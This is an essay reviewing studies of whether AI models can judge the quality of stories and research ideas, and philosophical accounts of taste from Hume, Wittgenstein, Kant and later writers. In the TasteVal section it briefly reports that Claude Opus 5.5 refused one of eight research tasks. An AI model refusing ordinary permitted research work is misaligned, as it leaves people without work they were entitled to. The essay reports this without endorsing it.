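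A judge is biased towards AI writing if it prefers AI stories to human stories that people rate equally. It is biased towards its own writing if it prefers its own stories to other models' stories that people rate equally, and other judges don't share that preference. If people prefer the same stories, the judge may simply be recognising quality.

The result would still depend on who gave the ratings, since trained readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues favoured AI passages less often than general readers did.

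## Tests against later results and editors' decisions

Readers' ratings can establish which of two stories those readers prefer. Choosing between research proposals also involves predicting how the work will turn out, and experts can agree on a prediction that proves wrong.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes two linked experiments by Si and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. Reviewers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from experts, at 5.64 and 4.84 on a ten-point scale. Researchers then carried out ideas from both groups, and reviewers scored the finished projects. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and 0.63 for the experts' ideas, and effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 and 0.05. The researchers changed about three experimental details per project but none of the proposed algorithms, so the ideas themselves probably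 caused the drop. A judge model that agreed with the first reviewers would have made the same mistake.

But people's opinions often agree with outcomes. *IdeaReward* (2026) treats conference reviews and later impact as evidence of an idea's quality. In 84.5% of the 200 cases checked, people preferred the idea whose paper had done best.

Several studies therefore test models against recorded outcomes instead of new human comparisons. The outcome may be an editor's decision, the attention that later researchers gave a paper, or the result of an experiment. These outcomes can conflict. For example, a paper in a leading journal may attract few citations yet report an effect that other laboratories confirm.

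### Predicting where a paper appeared

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' decisions. For their main test, they took 120 management papers from 19 journals and reduced each to a short pitch, keeping the research question and theory but removing the methods, results and names. Specialists on the team had sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige. Each tier had 30 pitches, so guessing a pitch's tier at random would be right 25% of the time.

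Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches and their tiers. They also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to place the test pitches in tiers, and each pitch received about three ratings. They gave 11 leading models the same task, along with written criteria. In a separate test, some of the models chose between two pitches from different tiers.

| Judge | Right tier out of four | Right choice between two |
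|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| 11 leading models, average | 31.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Editors' majority vote | 41.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | not tested |

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, beat the editors by 17.6 percentage points. But it had thousands of examples showing the boundaries between tiers, while the editors had to draw their own. Their agreement on exact tiers was low (a kappa of 0.05), and it was 0.31 on a related measure that gives credit for near misses. The editors' score also leaves out 31 pitches on which their votes tied.

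Boundaries between tiers also explain much of the leading models' poor results. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. A model that put every pitch in one tier would score 25% even if it could rank them all perfectly. Gemini was 16 points behind the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on tiers but only 7 points behind on pairs, where boundaries don't matter. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 from about chance to 55% on tiers, but only from 76% to 84% on pairs. GPT-4.1 could therefore already order most pairs correctly, and fine-tuning mainly taught it where the tiers lie. The editors didn't judge the pairs, so it is unclear whether any model orders pitches better than they do.

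Fine-tuning also made the models' confidence match their accuracy more closely. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller version, had an average expected calibration error of 0.09 across eight social sciences after fine-tuning, compared with 0.63 for GPT-5.5 without it. Gong and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were right in 94.6% of the 10% of predictions in which they were most confident. An editor could use such a model to pick out the clearest cases. But the model's confidence estimates how likely it is to have predicted a journal's tier correctly, not what share of researchers would prefer one pitch to another.

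### Quality, or what journals publish?

A model could reach 59% by recognising good ideas, or by recognising the topics and theoretical style that leading management journals favour. Gong and colleagues doubt that the models relied on topic and style, because they scored near chance before fine-tuning. But a model would need examples to learn which topics each tier favours, just as it might need them to learn to judge quality.

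In another, more informative test, they cut the pitches to short statements of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had apparently relied more on how the full pitches presented their ideas.

The model scored 46.7% on the new papers when trained on papers from 2015 to 2020, and 58.3% when trained on recent ones. Training on the older papers made it place about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards. The older set was also smaller, so age may not explain the whole difference. The GPT-4.1 model trained on management averaged 37.9% across seven other social sciences, while the best models trained within each of those fields scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

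The models seem to have learned some general signs of a promising idea and a good deal about particular fields and periods. These tests can't separate quality from what journals accept, because they all use the journal's tier as the right answer. A better test would take papers from the same tier and check whether the model's scores predict which findings hold up when other researchers repeat the studies.

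### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations by later researchers instead. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited considerably more than the other. They then trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Matching the dates matters because older papers have had longer to collect citations.

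Training raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference of 11 pairs is within sampling error. Tong and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25% and always picking the first paper would score zero. One of the largest gains was Qwen2.5-1.5B's, from 5.3% to 61.9%. A starting score that far below 25% suggests that the model's choices depended on the order of the papers or that its answers were unreadable, so some of the gain probably did not come from better judgement.

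The trained judge also did well on records other than the one it had learned from:

| Test | Qwen3-30B before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Gains of 8 to 12 points remained when the two papers shared an author and institution, or had very similar topics, so famous authors and fashionable subjects can't fully explain them. Reviewers and later researchers seem to respond to some of the same things in an abstract. These might include merit, but a clear summary or a broad claim could also attract both.

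Gong and colleagues object that citations depend on the journal's prestige and the author's connections, and that nobody can know a paper's future citations when choosing what to work on. Journal decisions come earlier but are also noisy, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed for conference decisions.

Tong and colleagues then used a citation-trained judge to train another model to propose research. Three other language models chose its ideas over those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the same training used an ordinary judge, so learning from citations accounts for only about a quarter of the gain over 50%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these results don't show whether they would have led to better research.

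### Comparing proposals with the next year's papers

Picking the better of two existing papers is easier than deciding what to work on next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers published in those areas between January and August 2026. For each paper, a judge model checked whether any proposal had the same problem, motivation, approach or research plan.

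Researchers don't often match one another either, so the benchmark's human level is the rate at which the 2026 papers match each other. On average, the models reached 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. The table gives the share of papers on machine learning systems that matched proposals from two models, each given a topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Plan |
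|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28% | 43% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 10% | 20% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

The models found some of the same problems as the researchers but hardly ever the same solutions. For example, the researchers and one AI both addressed the delay in fetching parts of a large model that aren't in fast memory. The researchers retrained the model to reuse recently fetched parts, while the AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need.

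The human level is a demanding standard because researchers writing in August could read papers from that spring, while the models' literature stopped in December. Papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in a typical set, although sets up to 17 times larger closed little of the gap. Most of the models were small or inexpensive versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

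Matching a human idea is also a poor guide to a proposal's merit. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but its proposals came last when 11 experienced reviewers scored a sample of proposals and papers without being told their source. Its proposals averaged 22.5 out of 100, compared with 38.5 for all the models and 49.5 for the papers.

Zhong and colleagues think proposals without a match are mostly weaker ideas, because reviewers gave them 46.6 for expected success and matched proposals 54.2. But the evidence is thin, since overall ratings were 37.9 and 39.2 and each group contained only 48 proposals. The unmatched proposals might instead be good ideas that nobody has tried yet. Reviewers correctly guessed that a proposal was AI-written 86% of the time and may have marked it down for that reason. The papers had a further advantage, because researchers could drop an approach that failed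 before writing about it.

### Choosing experiments that work

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured success by running experiments. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks with numerical scores. A sample task, which they left out of the benchmark, is to choose web pages for training a small language model. The model is then tested on how well it predicts unseen text in nine languages.

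The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The model under test then decides what to try next, until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or five days have passed. Twenty-four human experts, at least two on each task, worked under the same conditions with the same coding model. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

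The compute multiplier compares how much processor time people and models need to reach the same score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model uses all 40 hours and ends with a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Human experts have a multiplier of 1 however long they spend thinking, because only the time spent running experiments counts.

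Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to needing about 17 hours for what took the best expert 40. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the newest models indirectly, by comparing them with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converting the result to the human scale, because a direct comparison would give no credit for going beyond the expert's final score. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Still, the whole interval is above 1, and the baseline was the best human attempt rather than the average one.

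The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring the time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

In the test by Baig and colleagues, Fable 5 matched researchers' preferences between proposals less often than people did. That is compatible with a model beating experts on TasteVal, because the tasks differ. Someone comparing proposals has to judge how important each problem is and predict the outcome from a page of text. On TasteVal the problem is fixed, and a researcher can learn from a poor first choice and try something else. The final score doesn't depend on whether any expert would have liked the plan.

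Feedback seems to matter a good deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and validation scores from the models on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, which is closer to judging a proposal. The models could see the scores of earlier experiments in the same series. Random variation in training sets a minimum for the prediction error, and the best model's error was about halfway between that minimum and the error from simply repeating the last score. Even with the earlier scores, the models were much better at improving on a result than at predicting it.

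The winning submissions were also less original than readers might infer from the multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of the models' submissions, and none had a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may reward skilful combinations of known methods more than new ideas.

### Better designs for weaker questions

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested it separately with their benchmark, SnyderBench. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and supplied summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder as examples of good work. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was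 which. They judged separately which design would answer its own research question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's 9% of the time, but almost every model released from January 2026 onward beat them more than half the time. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese news article on the results, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of comparisons on design. On the value of the question, no OpenAI model won 50% of comparisons, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was the only model clearly ahead of Snyder.

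The design result is impressive, though some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and standards for studying cause and effect have since risen. The comparison of questions was less favorable to the models, because it compared their ordinary proposals with papers that had already proved influential and left out Snyder's less successful ideas.

Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better, and wonder whether the quality of a research question is a meaningful target at all. But random verdicts would have given the models about half the wins, and they consistently won less than that, so the graders must have shared some preference. It may have come from the AI graders, or from a preference among the students too weak to produce much agreement on single pairs, like general readers' preference for AI-written literary passages.

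Hall and Myers also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. This explanation is less likely here because the graders didn't know who had written each proposal, although some may have guessed.

### What the records leave out

Journal decisions, citations and experimental results exist only for work that people chose to do. The test by Gong and colleagues used only published papers, so it left out any good ideas that every journal had rejected. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, and a judge trained on early citations would learn to rank those papers low. TasteVal gives every researcher the same problem and measures the results directly, but it can include only work that can be scored quickly and reliably, which excludes research that takes years to show its value.

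A model can also pick the more successful of two papers without judging their quality, if its training text included their journals or citation counts. Researchers call this leakage, and the studies differ in how well they rule it out.

Gong and colleagues tested only papers published after June 2025, but the developers of leading models don't disclose all their training data, so those models may have been trained on some of the papers. Such leakage would have raised their scores. Their scores on tiers were still close to chance, but leakage could have helped them more on the pairs. GPT-5.4's 81.6% on citations is more doubtful, because the papers dated from 2024 or earlier and its training data may have covered their later success. The gains from citation training are less doubtful, because they also appeared on papers that came out after the release of the models that Tong and colleagues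 trained.

In IdeaTaste, the two models trained before 2026 reached about 26% of the human level on ideas, compared with 14% for the four newer models. This gives no sign that seeing the 2026 papers helped, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of leakage. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and keep them private. This is the strongest protection against leakage among the four studies, but it means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are representative.

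Private tasks and recent papers reduce leakage, but they don't show how untried ideas would have turned out. To learn that, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of proposals, including some that both the experts and the judge model had rejected.

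## Does judging quality rest on shared practice or on private sensation?

Researchers can find out how an untried idea turns out by carrying it out. To find out whether a cake is delicious, somebody has to eat it, and a language model can't. Suppose a model has read ten thousand reviews of a bakery and reports that its carrot cake is delicious. Whether there is anything wrong with that report depends on which of these questions we are asking:

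- What gives the word "delicious" its meaning, and has the model learned it?
- What entitles someone to say that the cake is delicious, and is reading reviews enough?
- What makes a prediction of other people's verdicts accurate?

Someone may be able to predict judgements of quality without being entitled to make them. A person born without taste or smell might forecast a bakery's sales better than anyone else, yet would sound odd saying "the carrot cake is delicious". A child who has just eaten a slice can say it without knowing what other customers think. Agreement tests and calibration studies measure how well a model predicts, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model understands a word like "delicious" or is entitled to use it.

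### Hume's judges and the key in the barrel

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), tried to reconcile two common beliefs. One is that beauty exists in the mind of whoever perceives it, so one person's feeling about a poem seems as good as another's. The other is that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby equal to Milton would seem as wrong as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume noticed that people accept the equality of tastes mainly when the works are close in quality. In tests of judge models, people similarly agree more often about pairs that are far apart in quality.

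Hume's solution was that some people judge better than others because a work affects them in ways it doesn't affect others. A true judge notices fine details (he called this delicacy), has practice in the art, has compared many works, is free from prejudice and has good sense. Hume thought that few people had all five qualities, and that their joint verdict was the standard of taste.

To explain delicacy, Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather thong is found at the bottom.

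The key proves that each man had detected something real. It also shows that each had missed what the other tasted, which is one reason to want a joint verdict. But it can't prove that the wine was good, or that a trace of iron made it worse. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, argues that Hume filled this gap with general rules about what pleases and displeases people. To win a dispute, a critic points to another work where a fault is so obvious that the opponent dislikes it too, then shows that the disputed work has the same fault to a smaller degree. Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's far hand is too large. Such a rule gives a reason but not a proof, because a hand out of proportion might not be a fault in a Cubist painting.

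Critics have often accused Hume of arguing in a circle. In the philosopher Peter Kivy's version of the charge, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works. It is hard to see how anyone could recognise delicacy in a critic without already knowing which features of a work are good. Good sense and freedom from prejudice are less of a problem, since people also show them outside the arts.

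Windsor replies that Hume had a separate way to identify good works, by seeing which ones people in different countries and centuries keep admiring. Homer pleased audiences in ancient Athens and still pleased readers in Hume's London. We can use rules drawn from such works to identify delicate critics, who can then judge new works. This breaks the circle, but the test of time is imperfect. Windsor points out that Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth. Works also survive partly because admirers preserve them, and later generations can't admire works that have been lost.

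Researchers risk similar circular reasoning if they choose human judges for agreeing with one another and then treat that agreement as evidence that they judge well. Casu and colleagues left out one person who matched the others less well. That person may have been careless, or may have noticed something real that the others missed.

Hume thought that even true judges would disagree about some things. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, without being wrong at any age. When seven readers prefer one story opening and three prefer the other, the three may have missed something or may want something else from a story. Hume would ask how much they had read, how closely they had paid attention and whether they were prejudiced. He regarded these as questions of fact, though people may well argue about the answers.

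Hume's account therefore depends on both shared practice and private sensation. Critics improve their ability to feel by comparing works and learning from one another, but their verdict is still a feeling.

### A diary of one sensation

Could a sensation give a word its meaning without any shared practice? Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), argued that it could not. He imagined a language that only its speaker could understand, because its words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know. The sensations must have no outward signs, such as wincing, or other people could learn the words from those. The argument runs roughly like this:

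1. A man wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation, so he writes "S" on every day that he has it. He can't explain "S" to anyone else. He tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes.
2. If this succeeds, it must settle which later uses of "S" are correct.
3. A week later he has a sensation and feels inclined to write "S" again. If "S" means whatever he is feeling now, he can't be wrong. If it means what he felt last week, all he has to go on is his impression that this is the same.
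4. Whatever seems correct to him therefore counts as correct, so there is no difference between using "S" correctly and only thinking so. He has made marks in a diary without giving them a meaning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, the problem is whether the man ever gave "S" a meaning to remember. Checking one memory against another doesn't help if nothing outside memory can confirm either. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Many readers have taken the argument to be about unreliable memory, but *Private Language* rejects that reading. An argument about unreliable memory would also threaten words for public things, since people have to remember what those mean too. The encyclopedia describes every interpretation of the argument as controversial, including its own.

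Wittgenstein then gives "S" a public use. Suppose the man discovers that his blood pressure rises whenever he writes "S". He can now tell people, without using an instrument, that his blood pressure is rising. But it no longer matters whether he has recognised the "same" sensation each time, because the prediction works either way.

He makes a related point with a story about beetles. Everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle", and nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or some might be empty, but people could still have a use for the word. If they did, "beetle" would not be the name of the thing in the box.

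The same reasoning applies to "delicious". Children learn the word at the table, among people who smile, ask for more or push their plates away. An adult can correct a child who calls food delicious just after spitting it out. If the word were only a label for a hidden feeling, nobody could teach it or correct its use.

### What the argument leaves open

Wittgenstein does not deny that sensations exist. When an imagined opponent accuses him of treating sensation as nothing, he answers that it is "not a something, but not a nothing either". He also says that no difference could be greater than the one between showing pain behaviour while in pain and showing it without pain.

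Sensation can still matter to taste, because the argument is about how words get their meanings, not about why people like cake. If carrot cake lost its flavour, people would stop asking for it and stop calling it delicious.

Wittgenstein also left open whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain", and he asked how anyone could find out. Anyone who claims that a model can or can't understand "delicious" without tasting food therefore needs a further argument.

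The argument gives only limited support to the idea that models can learn taste from text. The practice that gives "pain" its meaning includes groaning, flinching and comforting people, and text contains only descriptions of these actions. Text captures more of the practice of judging prose, because critics quote the sentences they are arguing about. A model trained on text can read both the sentence and the argument over whether it is elegant, but it can't taste a sauce that critics are arguing about.

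The private taste that researchers measure is one person's taste, which other people can discover from that person's ratings. Wittgenstein used "private" more strictly, for words that nobody but the speaker could understand, even in principle.

Wittgenstein discussed aesthetic words more directly in lectures in 1933 and 1938. Appelqvist, in *Wittgenstein and Aesthetics* (2023), explains that he treated music and architecture as complex systems with a history, and wanted to study them in much the same way as language. Students' notes from 1938 record his view that describing what people mean by a cultured taste means describing a culture. In one of his examples, a customer who knows about clothes tries on a suit. The customer hardly ever says "beautiful", but says that the sleeve is too short or the length is right, and later shows approval by wearing the suit. A judge model's mark out of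 ten leaves out most of these remarks and actions, and most of the culture behind them.

A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreement. Hume observed that everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but that critics turn out to mean different things by these words when they discuss particular works. A model could learn from text that "elegant" is a compliment without learning which sentences a given group of readers would call elegant. Testing it on particular sentences would show whether it had learned that too.

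### Kant's demand for agreement

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant distinguished what is beautiful from what is merely agreeable. Someone who finds a wine agreeable can add "to me". But Kant thought it would be ridiculous to defend one's taste by saying that a building or a poem is beautiful "for me", because calling something beautiful means demanding that everyone agree. Andow (2022) notes that philosophers usually cite this passage on this point.

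Kant did not think anyone could satisfy this demand by counting votes. If a hundred people praise a poem that leaves me cold, I may wonder whether I have missed something and read it again, but their enjoyment doesn't make me enjoy it. He compared this to hearing someone list the ingredients of a dish and point out that I like each one. I would still have to taste the dish before judging it.

Kant's view thus requires first-hand experience but doesn't make taste private. He thought the pleasure of beauty doesn't depend on wanting the object and comes from mental powers everyone shares, so people can reasonably demand that others agree. This demand differs from a prediction of how many people will agree, so "everyone ought to find this beautiful" can be true of an object that 70% of people find beautiful and false of one that 95% do.

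Researchers can test whether ordinary people make such a demand. Cova and colleagues (2019) asked 2,392 people in 19 countries to think of something they found very beautiful and imagine somebody disagreeing. Only 7% said that one person was correct and the other was not. This counts against Kant's description of what people mean by "beautiful". But people may tolerate disagreement about a favourite view or song more readily than the claim that Ogilby equals Milton. A survey also can't show whether they would be right to demand agreement.

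### Why "delicious" implies that someone has tasted

In the 1980 edition of *Art and Its Objects*, the philosopher Richard Wollheim argued that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience, and that people can pass them on only within narrow limits. Philosophers and linguists have since studied a related feature of everyday speech called the acquaintance requirement, which is the expectation that someone who calls a thing delicious or beautiful has experienced it. Ninan (2020), in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, compares sentences such as these.

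| Sentence | What it normally implies |
|---|---|
| The carrot cake is delicious. | The speaker has tasted the cake |
| The carrot cake is not delicious. | The speaker has tasted the cake |
| Nothing on the dessert table is tasty. | The speaker has tasted everything on the table |
| The carrot cake contains gluten. | Nothing about tasting |
| Apparently, the carrot cake is delicious. | Nothing about tasting |
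| The carrot cake might have been delicious. | Nothing about tasting |

"The cake is probably delicious" belongs with the last two. The expectation that the speaker has tried the thing also extends beyond praise and blame. For example, a person who says that a soup tastes as if it contains saffron has normally tried the soup. The expected taster can also be someone other than the speaker. A person can reasonably say "That cat food is tasty" when a cat keeps finishing its bowl. Linguists call this an exocentric use, meaning one that reports another person's or animal's taste.

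One explanation of the requirement is that people should assert only what they know, and nobody knows whether a cake is delicious without tasting it. This accounts for the first two sentences. It also fits the hedged ones, since a person who says "might" is not claiming to know.

The explanation has trouble with either-or statements. Suppose a guest says, "Either the crème caramel is delicious or the panna cotta is, but I couldn't tell which was which." The guest must have tasted one of them. But the rule about knowledge covers only single desserts, and the guest doesn't know which dessert is delicious. Ninan (2024), in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, considers adding a rule that nobody can know such an either-or statement without knowing which half is true. The guest is a counterexample, because they know the statement without knowing which half is true. The added rule would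 also wrongly imply that someone who says "either the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't" has tasted it.

Ninan was sympathetic to the knowledge explanation in 2014 but now prefers an expressivist one. On this view, someone who says "the crème caramel is delicious" expresses a liking for its taste, and nobody can like the taste of something they haven't tasted. The difficulty is explaining why "if the crème caramel was delicious, Bina will be pleased" expresses no such liking, even though it contains the same words.

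Ninan keeps an ordinary account of what the words mean and adds a condition for asserting them. Roughly, my experience settles whether the desserts I have tasted are delicious by my standards, and leaves the others open. I can assert a sentence if it is true however the open cases turn out. If I have tasted neither dessert, both could be horrible, so I can't say that one or the other is delicious. I can say that the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't, because that is true in every case. I can't say that nothing on the table is delicious until I have tried everything, because something I skipped might be. The account is persuasive because it covers all these sentences with one condition, whereas the knowledge explanation needs a new rule for each.

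### Predicting a verdict and taking sides

Willer and Kennedy (2019), in *Assertion, Expression, Experience*, also defend an expressivist explanation, and compare taste with morality. "Tax fraud is illegal, but I have no opinion about committing it" sounds normal, but it sounds odd if "illegal" is replaced with "wrong". The philosopher Charles Stevenson similarly argued in 1937 that recognising that most people approve of a thing is not the same as judging it good, because someone can recognise this without being any more inclined to favour it.

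Willer and Kennedy also discuss the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a man who doesn't care whether anyone's behaviour counts as harassment. The man might accurately predict whether people will call a serenade harassing, but Gibbard is puzzled about what the man could be doing if he "earnestly tries to take sides". A judge model with no preferences of its own would be in much the same position. It could predict for a developer what readers will choose, but it would have no side to take when readers disagree about quality.

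A model can easily respect this distinction in the bakery case. It can say "most customers will love the carrot cake" without claiming to have tasted it, and can support the prediction with reviews and sales. If it says "the carrot cake is delicious", users who know that it can't taste may assume it is reporting other people's verdicts, as with the remark about the cat food. Users who don't know may think it has tasted the cake. The prediction that most customers will love the cake could be right under either interpretation.

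Stories are a harder case. A judge model can read both of the openings it compares, whereas it must rely on reviews to judge a cake. But calling a film hilarious normally implies more than having received its contents. If the word expresses amusement, a model that has processed every line of a comedy without being amused isn't entitled to use it. This requirement matters much less for research plans, because people routinely accept a colleague's word that an experiment is well designed, just as they accept that a cake contains gluten.

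People sometimes accept another person's word about art. In *My Delicate Taste*, Fileva (2023) discusses a scene from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows* in which a music teacher believes her pupil Cordelia is a genius. A much better-qualified musician is appalled by Cordelia's playing. Fileva thinks the teacher could reasonably change her mind on his word alone. That seems right about whether Cordelia has talent, but his word would not make the teacher hear the faults. If a judge model's record were good enough, a reader could likewise accept its verdict on a text without seeing the text's merits or faults for themselves.

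### Kölbel on who is correct

If three readers prefer opening B after a careful second reading, are they mistaken? Kölbel (2016), in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, argues that they need not be, because whether it is correct to call something tasty, funny or beautiful can depend on who is judging. The rule has this form:

A person applies the word to a thing correctly if, and only if, the thing tends to produce a certain response in that person under favourable conditions.

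For "tasty" the response is pleasure in the flavour, for "funny" it is laughter, and for "beautiful" it is a kind of delight. Conditions are favourable when the person is, for example, awake, attentive and sober. People with different responses can therefore all be correct, but they can also make mistakes. Someone who calls a painting beautiful because a famous critic did, but who would get no delight from it even in favourable conditions, is using the word incorrectly.

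On this view, a 70% preference share for opening A means that A is the correct choice for about seven in ten readers and B for the rest, assuming that they all read under good conditions. This interpretation fits readers who give the same answer when researchers ask again. Kölbel's rule is less clear about torn readers, who choose A on some days and B on others, unless they read under better conditions on some of those days.

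Experts can still be useful. Kölbel distinguishes how often judges are correct by their own taste, how well they detect the features that cause people's responses, and how much other people admire their taste. The men who tasted iron and leather excelled at detecting features, a skill that is useful even to people with different tastes. But a verdict such as "this restaurant is better" is useful only to someone whose taste is similar enough to the judge's. Kölbel suggests that this is why people might ask an expert which vanilla ice cream is best, but nobody would ask one whether vanilla is tastier than chocolate.

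Unlike Wollheim, Kölbel accepts that people can legitimately call something beautiful on another person's word. Such a verdict is more likely to be wrong, because the source may be unreliable or have different taste. A model trained on one reader's past choices could be a good source for that reader and a poor one for everyone else. Whether the model could judge on its own behalf depends on whether it has the required kind of responses, and its agreement with readers can't show that it does. Kölbel (2020) later defended the same view of aesthetic judgement but found the case for a similar view of morality much less clear.

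### Could a language model be Hume's critic?

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) describes training chatbots on people's preferences as "effectively industrializing Hume's standard" because it combines many judges' verdicts. Karim reasons that users should agree about the results if the training captured a universal standard of taste, and that large differences between users would suggest that taste is subjective or depends on the situation.

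In Karim's experiment, 117 people in the United States rated four unnamed chatbots' answers to three everyday requests, such as drafting an email to a manager. Karim randomly assigned some to choose the most beautiful chatbot and others to choose one for their own use. The people choosing for beauty tended to pick shorter, more direct answers, while those choosing for themselves gave more weight to originality and the quality of the prose.

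These differences are a poor test of Hume's standard, because he expected most people to disagree and gave authority only to the few with five qualities, including delicacy and practice. Karim presumes that the people who supply training preferences are experts, but the comparison would fit only if companies selected them for those qualities. A reward model trained on a broad group of people is closer to an opinion poll. Agreement among users wouldn't establish a standard either, because they might share a passing fashion.

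There is a stronger argument for treating a language model as one of Hume's critics. It has read more fiction and criticism than any person could, and can compare a new story with examples from many periods. It has no friends or rivals among the writers it judges. It may pick up patterns of rhythm and wording that most readers miss. Its training text records which books people have continued to admire, so it has learned from something like Hume's test of time.

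Some of these advantages are real, but it is doubtful that models are free from prejudice. Author labels swayed models more than people in the experiment with Queneau's passages, and answer order also sways many judge models. A model can learn other people's prejudices from text even though it has no friends to favour.

A model's judgement may also not be independent. Hume's joint verdict carries weight partly because several good judges respond to the work for themselves. If a model learned to praise a novel from critics' reviews, its praise adds little to theirs, just as a second copy of the morning paper doesn't confirm the first. Its verdict on a new story is more informative, because it can identify something that no critic has described.

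Even without these problems, a model might have only half of what Hume meant by delicacy. Hume's ideal critics notice fine details and also feel pleasure or displeasure at them. A model could detect every flaw in a poem and predict how practised readers would feel about it. For Hume, such a model would be an excellent guide to the standard of taste, but the standard would still be made up of people's feelings.

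In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that models reproduce human language in general without taking part in the practice that gives it authority. A person who makes a claim can be challenged, has to defend or withdraw it, and may lose other people's trust. When a model makes the claim, people decide whether it is correct and are responsible for relying on it. In Fenoglio's view, more capable models would not change this, because the difference lies in their position in the practice rather than their abilities.

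This explains why a prize jury can't pass responsibility for its choice to a judge model, however well the model predicts jurors' votes. But Fenoglio also holds that no evidence about behaviour could show that a model takes part in the practice, so the argument can't help anyone tell a good judge model from a bad one. It also doesn't settle whether a model understands the words it uses. Wittgenstein thought that a person's behaviour gives criteria for whether they understand a word. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position in the practice.

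### What would count as evidence

The positions call for different evidence, and for most of them a high agreement score is not enough.

| Position | What would support a verdict or a judge | Is matching people's votes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Practised, unprejudiced critics reach the same verdict, and can point to features whose effects people recognise elsewhere | Only if the voters are such critics |
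| Wittgenstein | The judge uses the word as others do, including explaining it, correcting mistakes and acting on it | No, because choosing between two items is a small part of the practice |
| Kant | The person judging has felt the right kind of pleasure in the work | No |
| Willer and Kennedy, on plain taste claims | The speaker has had the experience that the words express | No, but it can support "people will like this" |
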